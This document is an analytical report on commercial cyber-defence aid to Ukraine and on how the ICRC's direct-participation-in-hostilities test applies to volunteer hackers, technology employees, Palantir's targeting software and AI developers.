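At first the effort was badly organised. Ukrainian offices often sent the same request to several companies, hoping one would respond, so engineers sometimes spent time on a product that Ukraine no longer needed. Companies without local contacts had trouble finding the right official, and some relied on Ukrainian firms to introduce them.

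In March 2022 Gregory Rattray and other cybersecurity executives set up the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative (CDAC), a nonprofit group that collected requests from Ukrainian agencies and infrastructure operators and passed them to its members. In its first year it handled more than 50 requests and arranged software, hardware and training that it valued at over $10 million. By May 2024 it estimated the total at $20 million to $30 million, far less than Microsoft alone says it gave. Its work slowed as companies made their own contacts in Ukraine and requests became more specialised, and it was also short of money.

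Under a British Foreign Office programme, Ukrainian agencies tell commercial security companies what they need, and Britain coordinates and pays for the work. Industry experts told Schroeder that the Foreign Office was very effective, partly because it faced fewer restrictions on mixing civilian and military aid.

Larger international bodies came later. In December 2023, 11 states formally set up the Tallinn Mechanism to coordinate civilian cyber aid to Ukraine. By the end of 2024 it had raised about $210 million for equipment, software, satellite links, training and help with responding to attacks. A separate group led by Estonia and Luxembourg, the IT Coalition, supports the Ukrainian armed forces. By May 2025 its 18 members had raised €1.1 billion in money and equipment.

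Some companies still prefer to deal with Ukraine directly. One executive told Schroeder that this was faster and produced more relevant support. Ukrainians who responded to NATO CCDCOE's survey in 2025 said that for coordination inside the country, too, personal contacts on Signal and WhatsApp often worked better than official channels. But coordination that relies on personal contacts can collapse when one of them changes jobs.

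### Did the companies make the difference?

Russian cyberattacks did much less damage than many experts expected. Four months into the war, Microsoft concluded that cyber defences had "proven stronger than offensive cyber capabilities", and gave much of the credit to cloud services and better threat intelligence, both of which it sells. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also thought the cyber defence of Ukraine was arguably the most effective in history.

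Ukrainian officials agree that foreign help was vital, and told Beecroft that it allowed them to respond to attacks on a scale they could not have managed alone. However, other factors may also explain Russia's limited success. Its hackers may have been badly prepared, or they may have wanted to keep Ukrainian networks working so they could spy on them. They may also have saved their best tools, since a missile can often achieve the same result. Ukraine had also spent eight years learning to deal with Russian attacks.

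Axon and colleagues think it reasonable to conclude that Ukraine's defences were effective, but say the reasons for the limited impact are unclear. Government figures don't make those reasons clear either. According to FREE Policy Briefs (2026), Ukraine recorded 403 critical and high-severity incidents in 2021 and 1,048 in 2022. The number fell to 367 in 2023 and 59 in 2024, even though total incidents nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024.

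The 94% fall in serious incidents could mean that the defences were improving or that Russia had switched from destroying systems to quietly spying on them. The figures also don't show how much foreign companies contributed compared with Ukraine's own defenders.

Espionage is the biggest gap in the evidence. Beecroft found that no company or government had a complete picture of Russian operations, and that some intrusions could be almost impossible to detect. Of the Russian intrusion attempts that Microsoft detected against 128 organisations outside Ukraine, 29% succeeded. The company thought this was probably an underestimate because most victims kept their data on their own servers, where Microsoft could see less.

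Independent researchers have had to rely heavily on the people who did the work. Beecroft interviewed staff from Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare, as well as British and Ukrainian officials. Schroeder spoke mainly to company executives and led DFRLab's *A Parallel Terrain* (2023), an earlier Atlantic Council study that likewise gives private companies a key role. These interviewees have inside knowledge, but most also have a stake in how the companies' work is described.

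Company staff were less certain about the effect of their work than their employers' publicity suggests. Dozens of company representatives told Schroeder that they had trouble finding out whether their help had worked. CDAC published a method for measuring this in 2024, two years after it began sending help. Microsoft, in another of its reports on the war, wrote that it was "not able to evaluate" the broader strategic impact of Russia's cyber operations.

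The evidence that the companies helped is strongest for specific actions. Moving data abroad meant that government records could survive a missile strike on the server that held them, whatever Russia's hackers intended. Finding Industroyer2 in time probably prevented blackouts. The available evidence doesn't show that the companies were the main reason Russia's cyber campaign achieved so little.

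### Who pays, and what Ukraine depends on now

Much of the early help was free. Recorded Future, a US threat intelligence company, donated software worth $10 million, and in November 2022 Microsoft promised to continue its free support through 2023. Ukraine or an allied government paid other companies under ordinary contracts. USAID, the US aid agency, funded commercial security services and worked with SpaceX to deliver 5,000 Starlink terminals in April 2022.

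Executives often told Schroeder, "We can't keep supporting Ukraine ourselves forever without government assistance." The United States allocated $113 billion in response to the war in its first year and a half, but Schroeder could find little information about how much of that went to digital aid. One executive thought that the government had concentrated on weapons and humanitarian help and left technology to others. In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said that European countries should provide the "overwhelming" share of future aid. As of late 2025 the United States was only an observer in the IT Coalition, although most of the companies the coalition wants to work with are American.

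Ukraine now depends on those companies. NATO CCDCOE surveyed and interviewed 39 people from 21 Ukrainian organisations between August and October 2025. More than 85% of the organisations relied heavily on US providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare. The sample is small, but it included government agencies and military organisations. Several technical experts said that changing supplier would mean rebuilding all their systems, because they had made the original choices in an emergency. Some organisations didn't know who would pay once subsidised or donated services ended.

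Ukraine has tried to reduce the risk. In 2024 the government adopted rules to keep state IT systems from becoming tied to a single supplier, and it is looking for alternatives to Starlink. It has also begun joining the EU Cyber Reserve, under which private companies agree in advance to help during a major incident. In October 2025 a bill on cooperation between the state and private cybersecurity companies reached parliament, more than three and a half years after the companies started work.

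Few of the people NATO CCDCOE consulted wanted to move the data back to Ukraine. Most thought Russian missiles and hackers were a greater danger to it than foreign courts, and one government official called foreign cloud services "a pragmatic necessity".

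## When does a civilian's computer work count as taking part in hostilities?

Most of the volunteers who flooded Russian websites with traffic were civilians, and so were most of the engineers who protected Ukrainian networks. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The same rule exists in customary law, so it also binds countries that never joined the treaty, such as the United States.

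No treaty defines direct participation in hostilities. Bosch (2014), in *The International Humanitarian Law Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, describes it broadly as the activities combatants normally carry out. Governments and courts have mostly relied on examples. Under Britain's military manual, civilians who operate an anti-aircraft gun or sabotage a military installation are participating directly, but those who work in a munitions factory are not. In 2008 the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia counted people who pass on military information for a belligerent's immediate use as direct participants, but not people who sell goods to a belligerent.

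Examples don't settle the harder cases. When the ICRC first gathered experts on the problem in 2003, the experts disagreed about a civilian who drives an ammunition truck in a combat zone. Everyone accepted that the enemy could attack the truck. But some thought the enemy could also attack the driver, even away from the truck, while others thought the driver kept full civilian protection. Michael Schmitt (2010), a scholar of the law of war who wrote a paper for the project, says the disagreement showed a pressing need for criteria for deciding such cases.

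About 40 experts took part, including government lawyers, military officers and academics, according to Schmitt, in *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. In 2009 the ICRC published the result, its *Interpretive Guidance*, written by the lawyer Nils Melzer. It is the ICRC's own view and doesn't bind states. Under the Guidance, an act is direct participation only if it meets three criteria:

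1. Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a belligerent's military operations or capacity. If it does no military harm, it must be likely to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects.
2. Direct causation: the harm follows directly from the act, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
3. Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to help one belligerent at another's expense by causing that harm.

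Suppose a volunteer floods an enemy country's railway ticket website with traffic. A week later, she uses the same program against a server that the enemy's army needs to organise its supplies. Neither operation causes physical damage, but she probably loses her protection from attack only during the second.

### How much harm is enough

The ICRC defines military harm as "essentially any consequence adversely affecting the military operations or military capacity" of a party, however small, so it doesn't have to involve violence. Clearing the enemy's mines, tapping its high command's communications or disrupting its logistics is enough, and spying on a military computer network can be. A failed attack can also count, because the test is the harm someone could reasonably have expected. If the flood is likely to delay the army's supplies, the volunteer meets the first criterion.

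The standard is much higher for an act that does no military harm, which must be likely to cause death, injury or destruction. Melzer lists several acts that fall short, including cutting off electricity, water or food and manipulating computer networks. These acts can cause great hardship, and humanitarian law may forbid them, but they are not direct participation unless they also affect the military. Taking a ticket site down for an afternoon is much less serious. A November 2025 report by Greipl and colleagues also doubts that denial-of-service attacks on civilian infrastructure, government offices or companies cause enough harm.

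However, an operation against a civilian company can meet the harm criterion. Mačák (2023), in *Will the centre hold?*, gives the example of an operation against a railway company's network that stops trains carrying military equipment. He also cites a case from January 2022, in which hackers calling themselves the Cyber Partisans said they had broken into the Belarusian railway's systems to disrupt Russian troop movements. The volunteer in the earlier example is therefore safer if the ticket site is separate from the system that schedules trains, but she may have no way of knowing whether it is.

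Some of the experts consulted for the 2025 report worried that the standard for military harm is too low online, where many activities could slightly affect an army, and asked whether the standard needed clarification. Greipl and colleagues did not propose a minimum amount of harm.

### How direct the link must be

Melzer interprets direct causation to mean that the act must cause the harm "in one causal step". This excludes work that only builds an army's ability to fight, such as designing weapons, supplying electricity or paying for ammunition. It normally also excludes writing attack software, though this can differ for some jobs at technology companies.

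Computer work can count as taking part in hostilities no matter how far away the civilian is or how long the effects take to appear. Someone who launches a network attack from another continent directly causes its effects, whereas a cook who feeds soldiers at the front doesn't directly harm the enemy.

When the volunteer's traffic overwhelms the logistics server, her act causes the harm in one step. But one home computer can rarely overwhelm a server, and thousands of people may be attacking at once. The ICRC addresses this problem with the example of a drone strike. The people who control the drone, mark the target and relay the orders all participate directly, although few of them would cause any harm alone. Each person's act counts if it is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation. One of several lookouts in an ambush also participates, even if the ambush would have succeeded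 without that lookout. By the same reasoning, sending only a little of the traffic probably doesn't exempt a volunteer who joins a coordinated flood of a military server.

Passing on information is harder to classify because somebody else has to act on it. If the volunteer broke into the server and gave her own army a convoy's exact position for a planned strike, she would be participating directly. Giving general information about the enemy is normally too remote from any particular harm to count. Mačák points out that refugees could otherwise lose their protection by telling the authorities which villages enemy troops had occupied.

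### Whether the act belongs to the war

A ransomware gang that shuts down an army's payroll system for money may do considerable military harm, but it isn't trying to help the other side. Its attack therefore has no belligerent nexus, and the police should deal with it.

This criterion concerns the objective purpose of the act, not what the person was thinking, because soldiers can't reliably judge a stranger's motives in the middle of an operation. A volunteer who joins an attack on an enemy server mainly because her friends are doing it can still lose her protection from attack. The ICRC makes an exception for people who have no idea what role they are playing, such as a driver who doesn't know there is a bomb in the vehicle. The owner of a hijacked computer sending attack traffic seems to be in the same position.

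Acts of self-defense against unlawful violence also lack a belligerent nexus. Mačák applies this to computers, arguing that people who protect their own networks from unlawful harm are not supporting either side.

The volunteer's attack on the ticket site may fail this criterion as well as the first. Greipl and colleagues question whether hackers' disruption of civilian government services far from the fighting has a belligerent nexus, even if the war clearly motivated it. They add that such attacks are still unlawful. The volunteer therefore keeps her protection when she attacks the ticket site, although she breaks humanitarian law, but she may lose it by attacking the military server without breaking any rule of that law. This is because civilians lose protection when they are a military threat, not as a punishment, so an enemy may use force against them during that time whether or not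 they have done anything wrong.

### Is the test too narrow?

Schmitt had proposed a different test, which would judge whether an act is direct by "the criticality of the act to the direct application of violence against the enemy". For example, collecting tactical intelligence on the battlefield would count, but analysing long-term strategy generally would not. Mechanics would participate directly if they prepared an aircraft for a particular combat mission, but not if they did its scheduled maintenance at a depot. Schmitt writes that this test won more support at the early meetings than tests based on a person's intent or distance from the front, although it did not satisfy everyone. He later criticised the Guidance's reference to "one causal step" as "unfortunate".

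The two tests give the same answer in all of these examples. They are more likely to differ when someone makes an important contribution that another person has to use. The experts disagreed, for example, about an insurgent who assembles a roadside bomb in a workshop. Melzer argues in the Guidance that assembling and storing the bomb doesn't directly cause the later harm, unlike planting and detonating it. A similar problem arises when someone writes malware suited to one military system and gives it to others to use. Under the one-step test, much depends on whether the writer already has a specific operation in mind.

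In the Guidance, Melzer rejects any standard that covers everyone who "materially" facilitates harm, because it would include the whole war effort and deprive large parts of the population of protection. He also argues that an act's importance is a poor guide to its directness. People who provide an army's food and money are not taking a direct part in hostilities, even though the army can't fight without them, while a lookout is taking a direct part even if he turns out not to be needed.

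This is a strong argument against a test based on importance alone, but a weaker one against Schmitt's version, which requires a link to the use of violence and would also exclude farmers and bankers. The main problem with Schmitt's test is that "critical" is a matter of degree, so a civilian may not know beforehand whether an enemy will consider a contribution critical enough. The one-step test is easier to apply, although Melzer has to add the rule about coordinated operations to make it fit modern warfare.

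Schmitt also thinks the harm criterion is too narrow because it ignores acts that strengthen one's own side. Civilians who repair a bombed runway so that aircraft can take off help their army more obviously than they harm the enemy, but the enemy has good reason to stop them. Schmitt would count both harm and benefit, and rely on the causation criterion to exclude remote contributions. Mačák resists a similar argument about people who maintain the defences of military computer systems. He replies that munitions workers also strengthen their side, and that almost everyone agrees they remain protected. Schmitt agrees about munitions workers, so the two disagree about how well the causation criterion can exclude remote contributions.

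Krebsbach (2017) argues more broadly in *Totality of the Circumstances* that the ICRC gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity. On this view, the Guidance essentially limits direct participation to the work of combat troops, although an enemy may also attack most soldiers in support units. But an army cook is a lawful target because he belongs to the armed forces, not because cooking is part of the hostilities. Commanders may still find the rule unfair, since an army can gain protection for a support job by giving it to a civilian.

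This debate changes little for most volunteer hackers, because flooding or wiping a military server counts as taking part in hostilities under either approach. The choice of approach is more likely to matter for people who supply tools, information or defences, many of whom work for companies.

### When participation starts and ends

Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they are taking part in hostilities. For someone fighting on the ground, that time includes travelling to the place of attack and back. A hacker usually has no journey, so the period covers the operation itself and any preparation that is an integral part of it. Preparing for a specific hostile act counts, but building a general ability to carry out unspecified attacks doesn't. In the ICRC's example, loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack the next day is direct participation, even if the crew will only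 choose the target during the flight, but moving the same bombs to a storehouse for some future use is not.

Malware complicates this because months can pass between the break-in and the damage. If the volunteer hides a wiper on the army's logistics server in January, during the war, and it erases the data in June, the delay doesn't break the causal link, just as it doesn't for someone who lays a mine. She is therefore participating when she plants the wiper.

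Her position between January and June is less certain. Greipl and colleagues report general agreement that civilians may lose protection when they start a delayed operation. Many experts would limit the loss to the time when the person controls the operation's launch or effects. On that view, if the wiper runs on a timer and the volunteer can no longer reach it, she would regain her protection soon after planting it. If she can still trigger or cancel it, an enemy might argue that she remains a target for five months. A good reply is that direct participation consists of specific acts, and merely being able to send a command is not an act. The 2025 report doesn't resolve this.

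If an employee planted wiper malware before the war began, planting it could not be direct participation, because there were no hostilities yet. Triggering it after the war began could be direct participation.

Mačák considers a related case in which a civilian uses a phone to send an army the coordinates of a target. He argues that the civilian's participation ends once the message is sent, even though the coordinates are still on the phone. The phone itself might remain a military objective while the information is useful.

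Civilians who repeatedly take part in hostilities lose protection from attack each time and regain it afterwards, which lawyers call the revolving door. If the volunteer attacks the military server every evening, the enemy may not lawfully attack her the next morning. Israel's Supreme Court was stricter in 2006. It held that civilians who join a terrorist organisation and commit a series of hostile acts with short rests in between lose protection for the whole series, because each rest is only preparation for the next act.

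In the Guidance, Melzer calls the revolving door "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law. He argues that someone who has fought several times might not fight again, and that soldiers can't reliably identify civilians who intend to. If an army could attack people based on such guesses, it would kill many who had stopped fighting or never started. He accepts that the rule makes it harder to respond to civilians who fight, but thinks this is tolerable while they act sporadically.

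Hackers can lose and regain civilian protection from attack very quickly, a pattern known as the "revolving door". A denial-of-service attack may last only a few hours, and by the time the enemy has traced it, the hacker may have regained protection. The French defence ministry wrote in 2019 that targeting such people remained rare because they were difficult to identify. Mačák warns that such targeting may become more common because governments have become much better at tracing attacks.

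### Members of organised armed groups

The revolving door doesn't protect members of an organised armed group fighting for a party to the conflict. The enemy may attack them at any time until they leave the group, even while they sleep. The ICRC considers this fair to regular soldiers, whom an enemy may also attack at any time. Without this rule, groups would have an incentive to act as "farmers by day and fighters by night".

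Melzer defines members of a group as people with a "continuous combat function", which means that their lasting role in the group involves direct participation in hostilities. Someone the group has recruited, trained and equipped for this role can be a member before their first attack. Recruiters, fundraisers and propagandists, however committed, are not members in this sense unless they also take part in the hostilities. People stop being members in this sense when they permanently take up a non-combat role or return to civilian life, even if they don't announce it.

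In a war between states, the group must also belong to one of them. This requires at least an informal relationship, and in practice the group has to fight on the state's behalf and with its agreement. The agreement can be tacit, so a hacker group may belong to a state even if the government says the group is independent.

Most hacker groups probably don't meet these conditions, and Greipl and colleagues consider their members civilians in most cases. The test would probably not cover a subscriber to the IT Army of Ukraine who runs the attack program now and then. Members of its skilled inner group would be at greater risk if they regularly broke into military systems for Ukraine. Attacks on booking systems or alcohol certification do not clearly amount to hostilities, so a group that did nothing else would be hard to describe as an armed force.

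Membership can cost people their protection without giving them a combatant's immunity from prosecution, which depends on further conditions.

### How far states agree

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is an unofficial guide to the international law of cyber operations, written by a group of experts and edited by Schmitt and Liis Vihul. The experts generally accepted the ICRC's three criteria. They called a denial-of-service attack on an enemy's external military systems an "unambiguous example" of direct participation, which supports the conclusion about the logistics server. They said the same about gathering information on enemy operations by cyber means and passing it to one's own armed forces. Mačák thinks the second example goes too far, because the information may have no connection with any particular attack.

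Fewer states have given a clear answer. In his 2023 survey, Mačák found that Colombia and Denmark had endorsed the three criteria in general, and that France and Germany had done so specifically for cyber operations. France says that civilians participate directly if they break into a military system to collect tactical intelligence for an attack. Germany takes a similar but more cautious position, saying only that sending targeting information for an attack "could suffice". Norway uses much the same criteria, but its manual and Denmark's also consider a person's intent.

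Other governments use different tests or none. The United States decides case by case, and some American military lawyers prefer this for cyber operations because it is more flexible. In a 2021 statement, the United Kingdom seems to require the operation to amount to an attack in the legal sense. On that view, the volunteer might not lose her protection for a flood that only made the logistics server unavailable for a few hours. Brazil said in 2021 that the question was unsettled. Russia told a UN meeting in 2020 that it was "very difficult (if not impossible)" to distinguish combatants from non-combatants in virtual space.

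These differences matter because the state that the volunteer is attacking will decide whether to use force against her, probably based on its own interpretation of the law. A court could examine that decision only afterwards.

### What an attacker must do when in doubt

The ICRC holds that an attacker must take all feasible precautions to find out whether a person is a civilian and, if so, whether that civilian is participating directly. If doubt remains, the attacker must presume the person is protected. The Tallinn Manual's experts disagreed about whether this presumption applies to direct participation.

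Greipl and colleagues firmly supported the presumption in November 2025. Their conclusions are those of the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, not necessarily those of the experts they consulted. They found that a civilian who hacks to disrupt a belligerent's military operations will probably lose protection, but only for the duration of the operation. Using a smartphone near the fighting is not enough to lose it. Civilians film soldiers for many reasons, such as warning their families or collecting evidence of crimes, so a soldier may not assume from a raised phone alone that its owner is helping the enemy. Armies have reportedly already attacked civilians on this kind of suspicion.

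A civilian does not lose protection just by installing a phone app that can report troop movements or help with denial-of-service attacks, even if the app then works in the background. Protection depends on how the person uses the app. Someone who installs a program like the IT ARMY Kit and forgets about it is therefore more clearly protected than someone who deliberately leaves it running against a military server.

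The presumption is especially important online because the evidence is often poor. An army under a denial-of-service attack mainly sees the addresses of the machines sending the traffic, and many of those may belong to people who don't know their computers have been hijacked. The 2025 report recommends that armies give their forces clear rules on what they may do when they can't establish the facts. It also recommends that governments avoid drawing civilians into such work where feasible, and that governments that do involve civilians make them part of the armed forces or at least tell them about the risks.

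Even when a civilian is clearly taking part in hostilities, other rules limit how the enemy may respond. It may not attack her if the expected harm to other civilians would be excessive. The ICRC also says the enemy may use no more force than it needs, although some experts dispute parts of the Guidance. Mačák notes that an army may prefer to disable the hacker's device or network instead, provided it is a military objective. If the hacker lives in a country that is not at war, the United Nations Charter, the law of neutrality and human rights law would usually rule out killing her.

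## Which jobs at a technology company could cost an employee protection from attack?

An employee of a technology company loses her protection from attack only while her work meets all three of the ICRC's criteria, even if the company's main customer is an army. Her job title isn't enough to determine whether it does, because two engineers with the same title may do very different work, and one engineer's work may change from hour to hour.

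The table applies the criteria to employees in a country at war.

| Work | Does it cost protection? | Deciding criterion | How contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| General product engineering | No | Direct causation | Very little |
| Patching civilian systems | No | Belligerent nexus | Little, unless an army also relies on the system |
| Sharing threat intelligence | Usually not, but it can if the information guides a particular attack | Direct causation | Moderately, when the information helps to defend a military |
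| Hosting military data | Probably not | Direct causation | Somewhat |
| Defending a military network during an attack | Possibly | Harm and direct causation | Heavily |
| Running targeting software | Probably, if the results feed into particular strikes | Direct causation | Little for a particular strike, heavily for a whole campaign |
| Breaking into an enemy military system | Usually | Harm | Little, if the intrusion affects military operations |

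### The easier cases

Most jobs at a technology company are only distantly connected to the fighting. The ICRC's 2009 Guidance on *Direct Participation in Hostilities* classifies supplying an army with electricity as indirect participation, and an engineer who works on a database that an army happens to buy is in a similar position. Mačák also excludes from direct participation some work that companies do specifically for armed forces, such as developing generic cyber tools, training military cyber staff and strengthening defences before an attack.

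Greipl and colleagues compare employees who produce and sell malware with munitions workers, who normally keep their protection. They reach the same conclusion about employees who look for zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about, even if the company shares the flaws with a belligerent. The comparison with munitions workers works best for a tool that the customer can use whenever it likes. The Guidance makes an exception for design and production that are an integral part of a specific military operation. By that reasoning, an engineer who adapts malware overnight for a raid on one radar station the next morning might lose her protection.

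People who patch or defend civilian systems may hinder an army's operations without taking part in hostilities. Horowitz, who works for the ICRC, explains that an employee's act of blocking an unlawful attack on a water company lacks a belligerent nexus. The case is harder if the system also serves a military base, because the enemy may then be entitled to attack it and the exception for defence against unlawful violence might not apply.

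Employees who store military data are also fairly unlikely to lose their protection, though the data itself is less safe. According to Pwn All The Things' *No, Tech Companies and Cybersecurity Firms Aren't Close to Becoming Direct Participants*, a newsletter post about companies that help Ukraine, hosting a military's files fails the direct causation test. Russia could probably delete the Ukrainian military's files from a commercial cloud lawfully, but it would be much harder to justify a wiper that also hit the cloud's other customers. Schmitt takes a broader view, telling Zero Day in 2022 that Russia could cite "anything that would allow the Ukrainians to support their war-sustaining efforts" to justify an attack. That could include storage, but the Guidance expressly excludes activities that merely sustain a war from direct participation.

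An employee who breaks into an enemy's military network is among the most likely to lose protection, much like a volunteer who attacks an army's logistics server. Staff at a company that sells the same capability to an army, which then carries out the intrusion itself, probably keep their protection. So does an employee who breaks into a civilian company, unless the intrusion is harmful enough to meet the first criterion.

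### Sharing threat intelligence

A threat intelligence analyst who gives an army the location of a server that a hacking group is currently using runs a much greater risk of losing protection from attack than one who publishes a report on the group's methods. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, told Zero Day that a company could tell Ukraine about Russian hacking without its staff participating directly in hostilities. But if the company supplied the address of a Russian system and Ukraine then attacked it, the help might count as direct participation.

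The ICRC's experts discussed a similar case that didn't involve computers. A civilian woman repeatedly looked into a building where soldiers were sheltering, to show the attacking forces the soldiers' location. The experts considered the importance of her information to that particular attack decisive. A weekly malware report would rarely be that important to any one operation.

Information can also help an army defend itself. Greipl and colleagues say that sharing threat intelligence to protect civilian objects isn't direct participation, but that sharing it to protect a military objective might be. Horowitz thinks an analyst could lose her protection by sharing intelligence only in exceptional cases. Her report may not directly cause any harm, even if she knows who the hackers are and what the army will do with it.

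### Defending a military network

Greipl and colleagues list defending military networks among the activities that "could amount to direct participation in hostilities". They don't say which defensive tasks would qualify, and they insist on judging each case separately. Some defensive work could therefore cause an employee to lose protection from attack, but it doesn't follow that every security engineer with a military customer is a target.

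The argument for including some defensive work begins with the law's definition of an attack, which covers violence "in offence or in defence", so defence isn't automatically exempt. Clearing the enemy's mines counts as military harm, and by analogy, an engineer who removes Russian intruders from an army's command network ends a Russian military operation. She does this in one step, by cutting off their access, and her purpose is to help the army.

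Pwn All The Things reaches the opposite conclusion about almost the same example, in which a security company finds the Russian military's malware and patches systems to stop it. The post accepts that this directly harms Russian military capability and that the company acts to help Ukraine. It still denies that the employees participate directly, because the harm must be "of a specifically military nature" or involve death, injury or destruction. On this view, supplying security software is far from direct participation, even for military networks.

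The difficulty is that stopping a military hacking operation does look like military harm, just as clearing mines does.

The post makes a better argument about causation. Americans who build HIMARS rocket launchers for Ukraine contribute to far more harm than most security companies do, yet they aren't direct participants, because Ukrainian soldiers fire the rockets. A company that sells antivirus software to an army has an even weaker link to the fighting. This argument is persuasive for ordinary vendors, including those that send out routine updates, but it doesn't cover an employee who operates the army's systems and fights off intruders herself.

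Gill also excludes the removal of Russian malware from Ukrainian networks, because it "does not rise in my view to the threshold of an attack". This reasoning fits the ICRC's standard less well than the stricter one the United Kingdom seems to prefer.

Schmitt told Zero Day that protecting Ukrainian banks would not be an issue but that protecting military networks could be, because it directly helps Ukraine sustain the war. He added that the answer depends on what each employee is doing. Helping to sustain the war is too broad a criterion to fit the ICRC's test. A minority of the Tallinn Manual's experts went further and counted even maintaining the passive defences of military systems as direct participation in hostilities. Mačák rejects that view by pointing to munitions workers.

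Mačák takes a position between these extremes. Hardening a network in advance doesn't qualify because it only maintains an army's capacity, and restoring it after an operation has ended doesn't qualify because it doesn't cause enough harm. A "hack-back", in which the defender breaks into the system that the attack came from, can qualify, as can other action that impedes or thwarts a military operation while it is under way.

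Suppose a company assigns an engineer to an army's logistics network. On Monday she installs security updates, and on Tuesday she finds enemy intruders and spends three hours locking them out. On Wednesday she rebuilds the computers they damaged. On Thursday she breaks into the enemy's server and disables it. Under Mačák's distinctions, she keeps her protection on Monday and Wednesday and probably loses it during the operation on Thursday. Her status on Tuesday is disputed. There is a good case that she participates directly in hostilities for those three hours, because she is defeating a particular military operation as it happens, but also a good case for caution, because much of her work is the same as she would do for a bank.

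She couldn't easily rely on the exception for self-defence, because humanitarian law normally lets an enemy attack a military logistics network. It probably wouldn't help her that the enemy had started the war illegally either, since humanitarian law applies equally to both sides. These are inferences from the general rules.

An antivirus analyst who writes one signature to protect all her company's customers, including an army, is less likely to lose her legal protection. Blocking the malware may thwart a military operation, but protecting every user of a product doesn't look like an act designed to support one side. Switching on special protection for an army's computers during an attack would be closer to the engineer's work on Tuesday. Neither Mačák nor Greipl and colleagues discuss these two cases, so these answers are also inferences.

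Companies tend to describe their work as defensive. Microsoft cited its purely defensive role when it told Zero Day that it saw "no meaningful risk" of blurring the line between government and civilian combatants. Recorded Future's licence allowed Ukraine to use its donated software only for defence. Such limits reduce the risk that employees will take part in an attack, but they don't settle the harder question of whether employees could lose their protection by defending a military.

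### When employees don't know the military effect of their work

An employee who defends a power company may detect an intruder without knowing who it is. It could be a criminal seeking a ransom or a military unit that considers the power station a military objective. Greipl and colleagues say this uncertainty raises doubts about whether the employee's work can be direct participation at all.

Horowitz applies the ICRC's exception for people unaware of their role to employees like this one. But an army whose hackers have lost access to a network can't tell whether the engineer who shut them out thought she was stopping thieves or was working with her country's military command, since the hackers lose access either way.

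Mačák notes that companies may defend systems mainly to protect their reputation or share price, or to avoid legal liability, but he would judge their work by its outward purpose rather than by those motives. Work that affects both sides equally has no belligerent nexus.

Judging acts by their outward purpose conflicts somewhat with making an exception for people who are unaware of their role. Presuming that civilians are protected in cases of doubt reduces this tension. Horowitz recommends that states tell their forces which facts to look for when they assess a company's work. Companies can state publicly that their staff aren't taking part in hostilities, but if they don't, the army still has to check whether they are.

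The exception for unawareness is narrow. An engineer who knows that an army uses her software to choose targets isn't totally unaware of her role, even if nobody tells her which building it will bomb. Not knowing the law is different from not knowing one's role. Mauro Vignati, an ICRC adviser, said that when his organisation raised these risks with several technology companies, they replied, "We were not aware about this." Their staff may have known exactly what they were doing for an army without knowing that it could make them targets.

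Legal protection has practical limits too. Pwn All The Things warns that Russia could still sanction a company that helps Ukraine, prosecute its staff or hack its systems. Russia could also ignore the law and attack the staff anyway.

### Palantir and targeting software

After Iran threatened 18 American technology companies in March 2026, Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, a doctoral candidate at Newcastle University, asked whether Iran could lawfully attack the companies' employees. Her analysis, *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (Völkerrechtsblog, July 2026), uses Palantir as its main example and covers only employees in countries that are parties to the conflict.

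The most relevant Palantir products are Maven, which uses AI to search large amounts of data for threats and possible targets, and Gotham, which can direct sensors on drones and satellites. NBC News and the *Washington Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Palantir's systems had helped identify potential targets in Iran. The company also uses forward-deployed engineers, civilian employees who work closely with a customer to set up and configure Palantir's software.

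A person who identifies targets or analyses tactical intelligence for attacking forces can participate directly in hostilities even if a soldier makes the final decision, as in a drone strike. Palantir says that Maven "does not make lethal decisions" and that people choose and approve the targets, but this doesn't settle whether its employees participate directly.

Keskin Kalyon concludes that most Palantir employees keep their protection, including human resources staff, engineers who build general AI infrastructure and data scientists who don't work on particular operations. An employee who maintains hospital software is even less connected to the fighting. Palantir's defence contracts and its chief executive's statements might show that the company supports one side, but she argues that it would be wrong to attribute this purpose to every employee.

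Employees who provide tactical information for a particular operation are at much greater risk of losing protection. If an engineer uses Maven to produce a target list for that night's strikes, most lawyers would accept that her work is an integral part of the strikes.

Keskin Kalyon goes further and argues that an engineer who operates Maven or Gotham in the campaign against Iran may participate directly even without knowing which strikes will follow. She treats "the ongoing US targeting campaign" as the specific operation and relies on Melzer's argument about military trainers. Training soldiers in general isn't direct participation, but training them for a predetermined hostile act can be. Melzer wrote that this doesn't depend "on whether the trainer knows precisely when or where" the act will happen.

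The comparison supports only part of her conclusion. Melzer's trainer may not know the time or place, but he is still training people for a predetermined act or operation. A campaign may consist of thousands of strikes over several months, many of them still unplanned when the engineer does her work. The Guidance requires a "concrete and coordinated tactical operation", which suggests something much smaller. If a whole campaign were enough, it would also be harder to explain why people who make bombs for that campaign keep their protection.

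Keskin Kalyon says that employees lose protection only while they carry out the relevant activities. But if the whole campaign counts as one operation, an enemy could argue that their participation continues overnight and at weekends. Her approach needs a clear rule that engineers regain protection when they stop operating the system.

Many of the employees who concern her would lose their protection under a narrower rule anyway. The Guidance already covers someone who loads bombs for the next day's attack without knowing the targets. An engineer who runs the software while it prepares the next batch of strikes could likewise be part of those strikes without knowing the details. This reasoning doesn't require treating the campaign as one operation, and it doesn't cover an engineer who spends the same week improving Maven's search function for later use.

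Keskin Kalyon's test is still narrower than one based on the importance of a person's work. Schmitt has argued that Iranian nuclear scientists might be direct participants because their work has military significance. Keskin Kalyon rejects that approach because a state could use it to justify attacking almost any specialist at a company its enemy relied on.

### What this means for people who work on AI

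The same reasoning suggests that people who train a general AI model keep their protection, even if an army later uses the model. They are building a capability, like the engineers who work on Palantir's general AI infrastructure. This is an inference, since Keskin Kalyon didn't consider the developers of frontier models separately.

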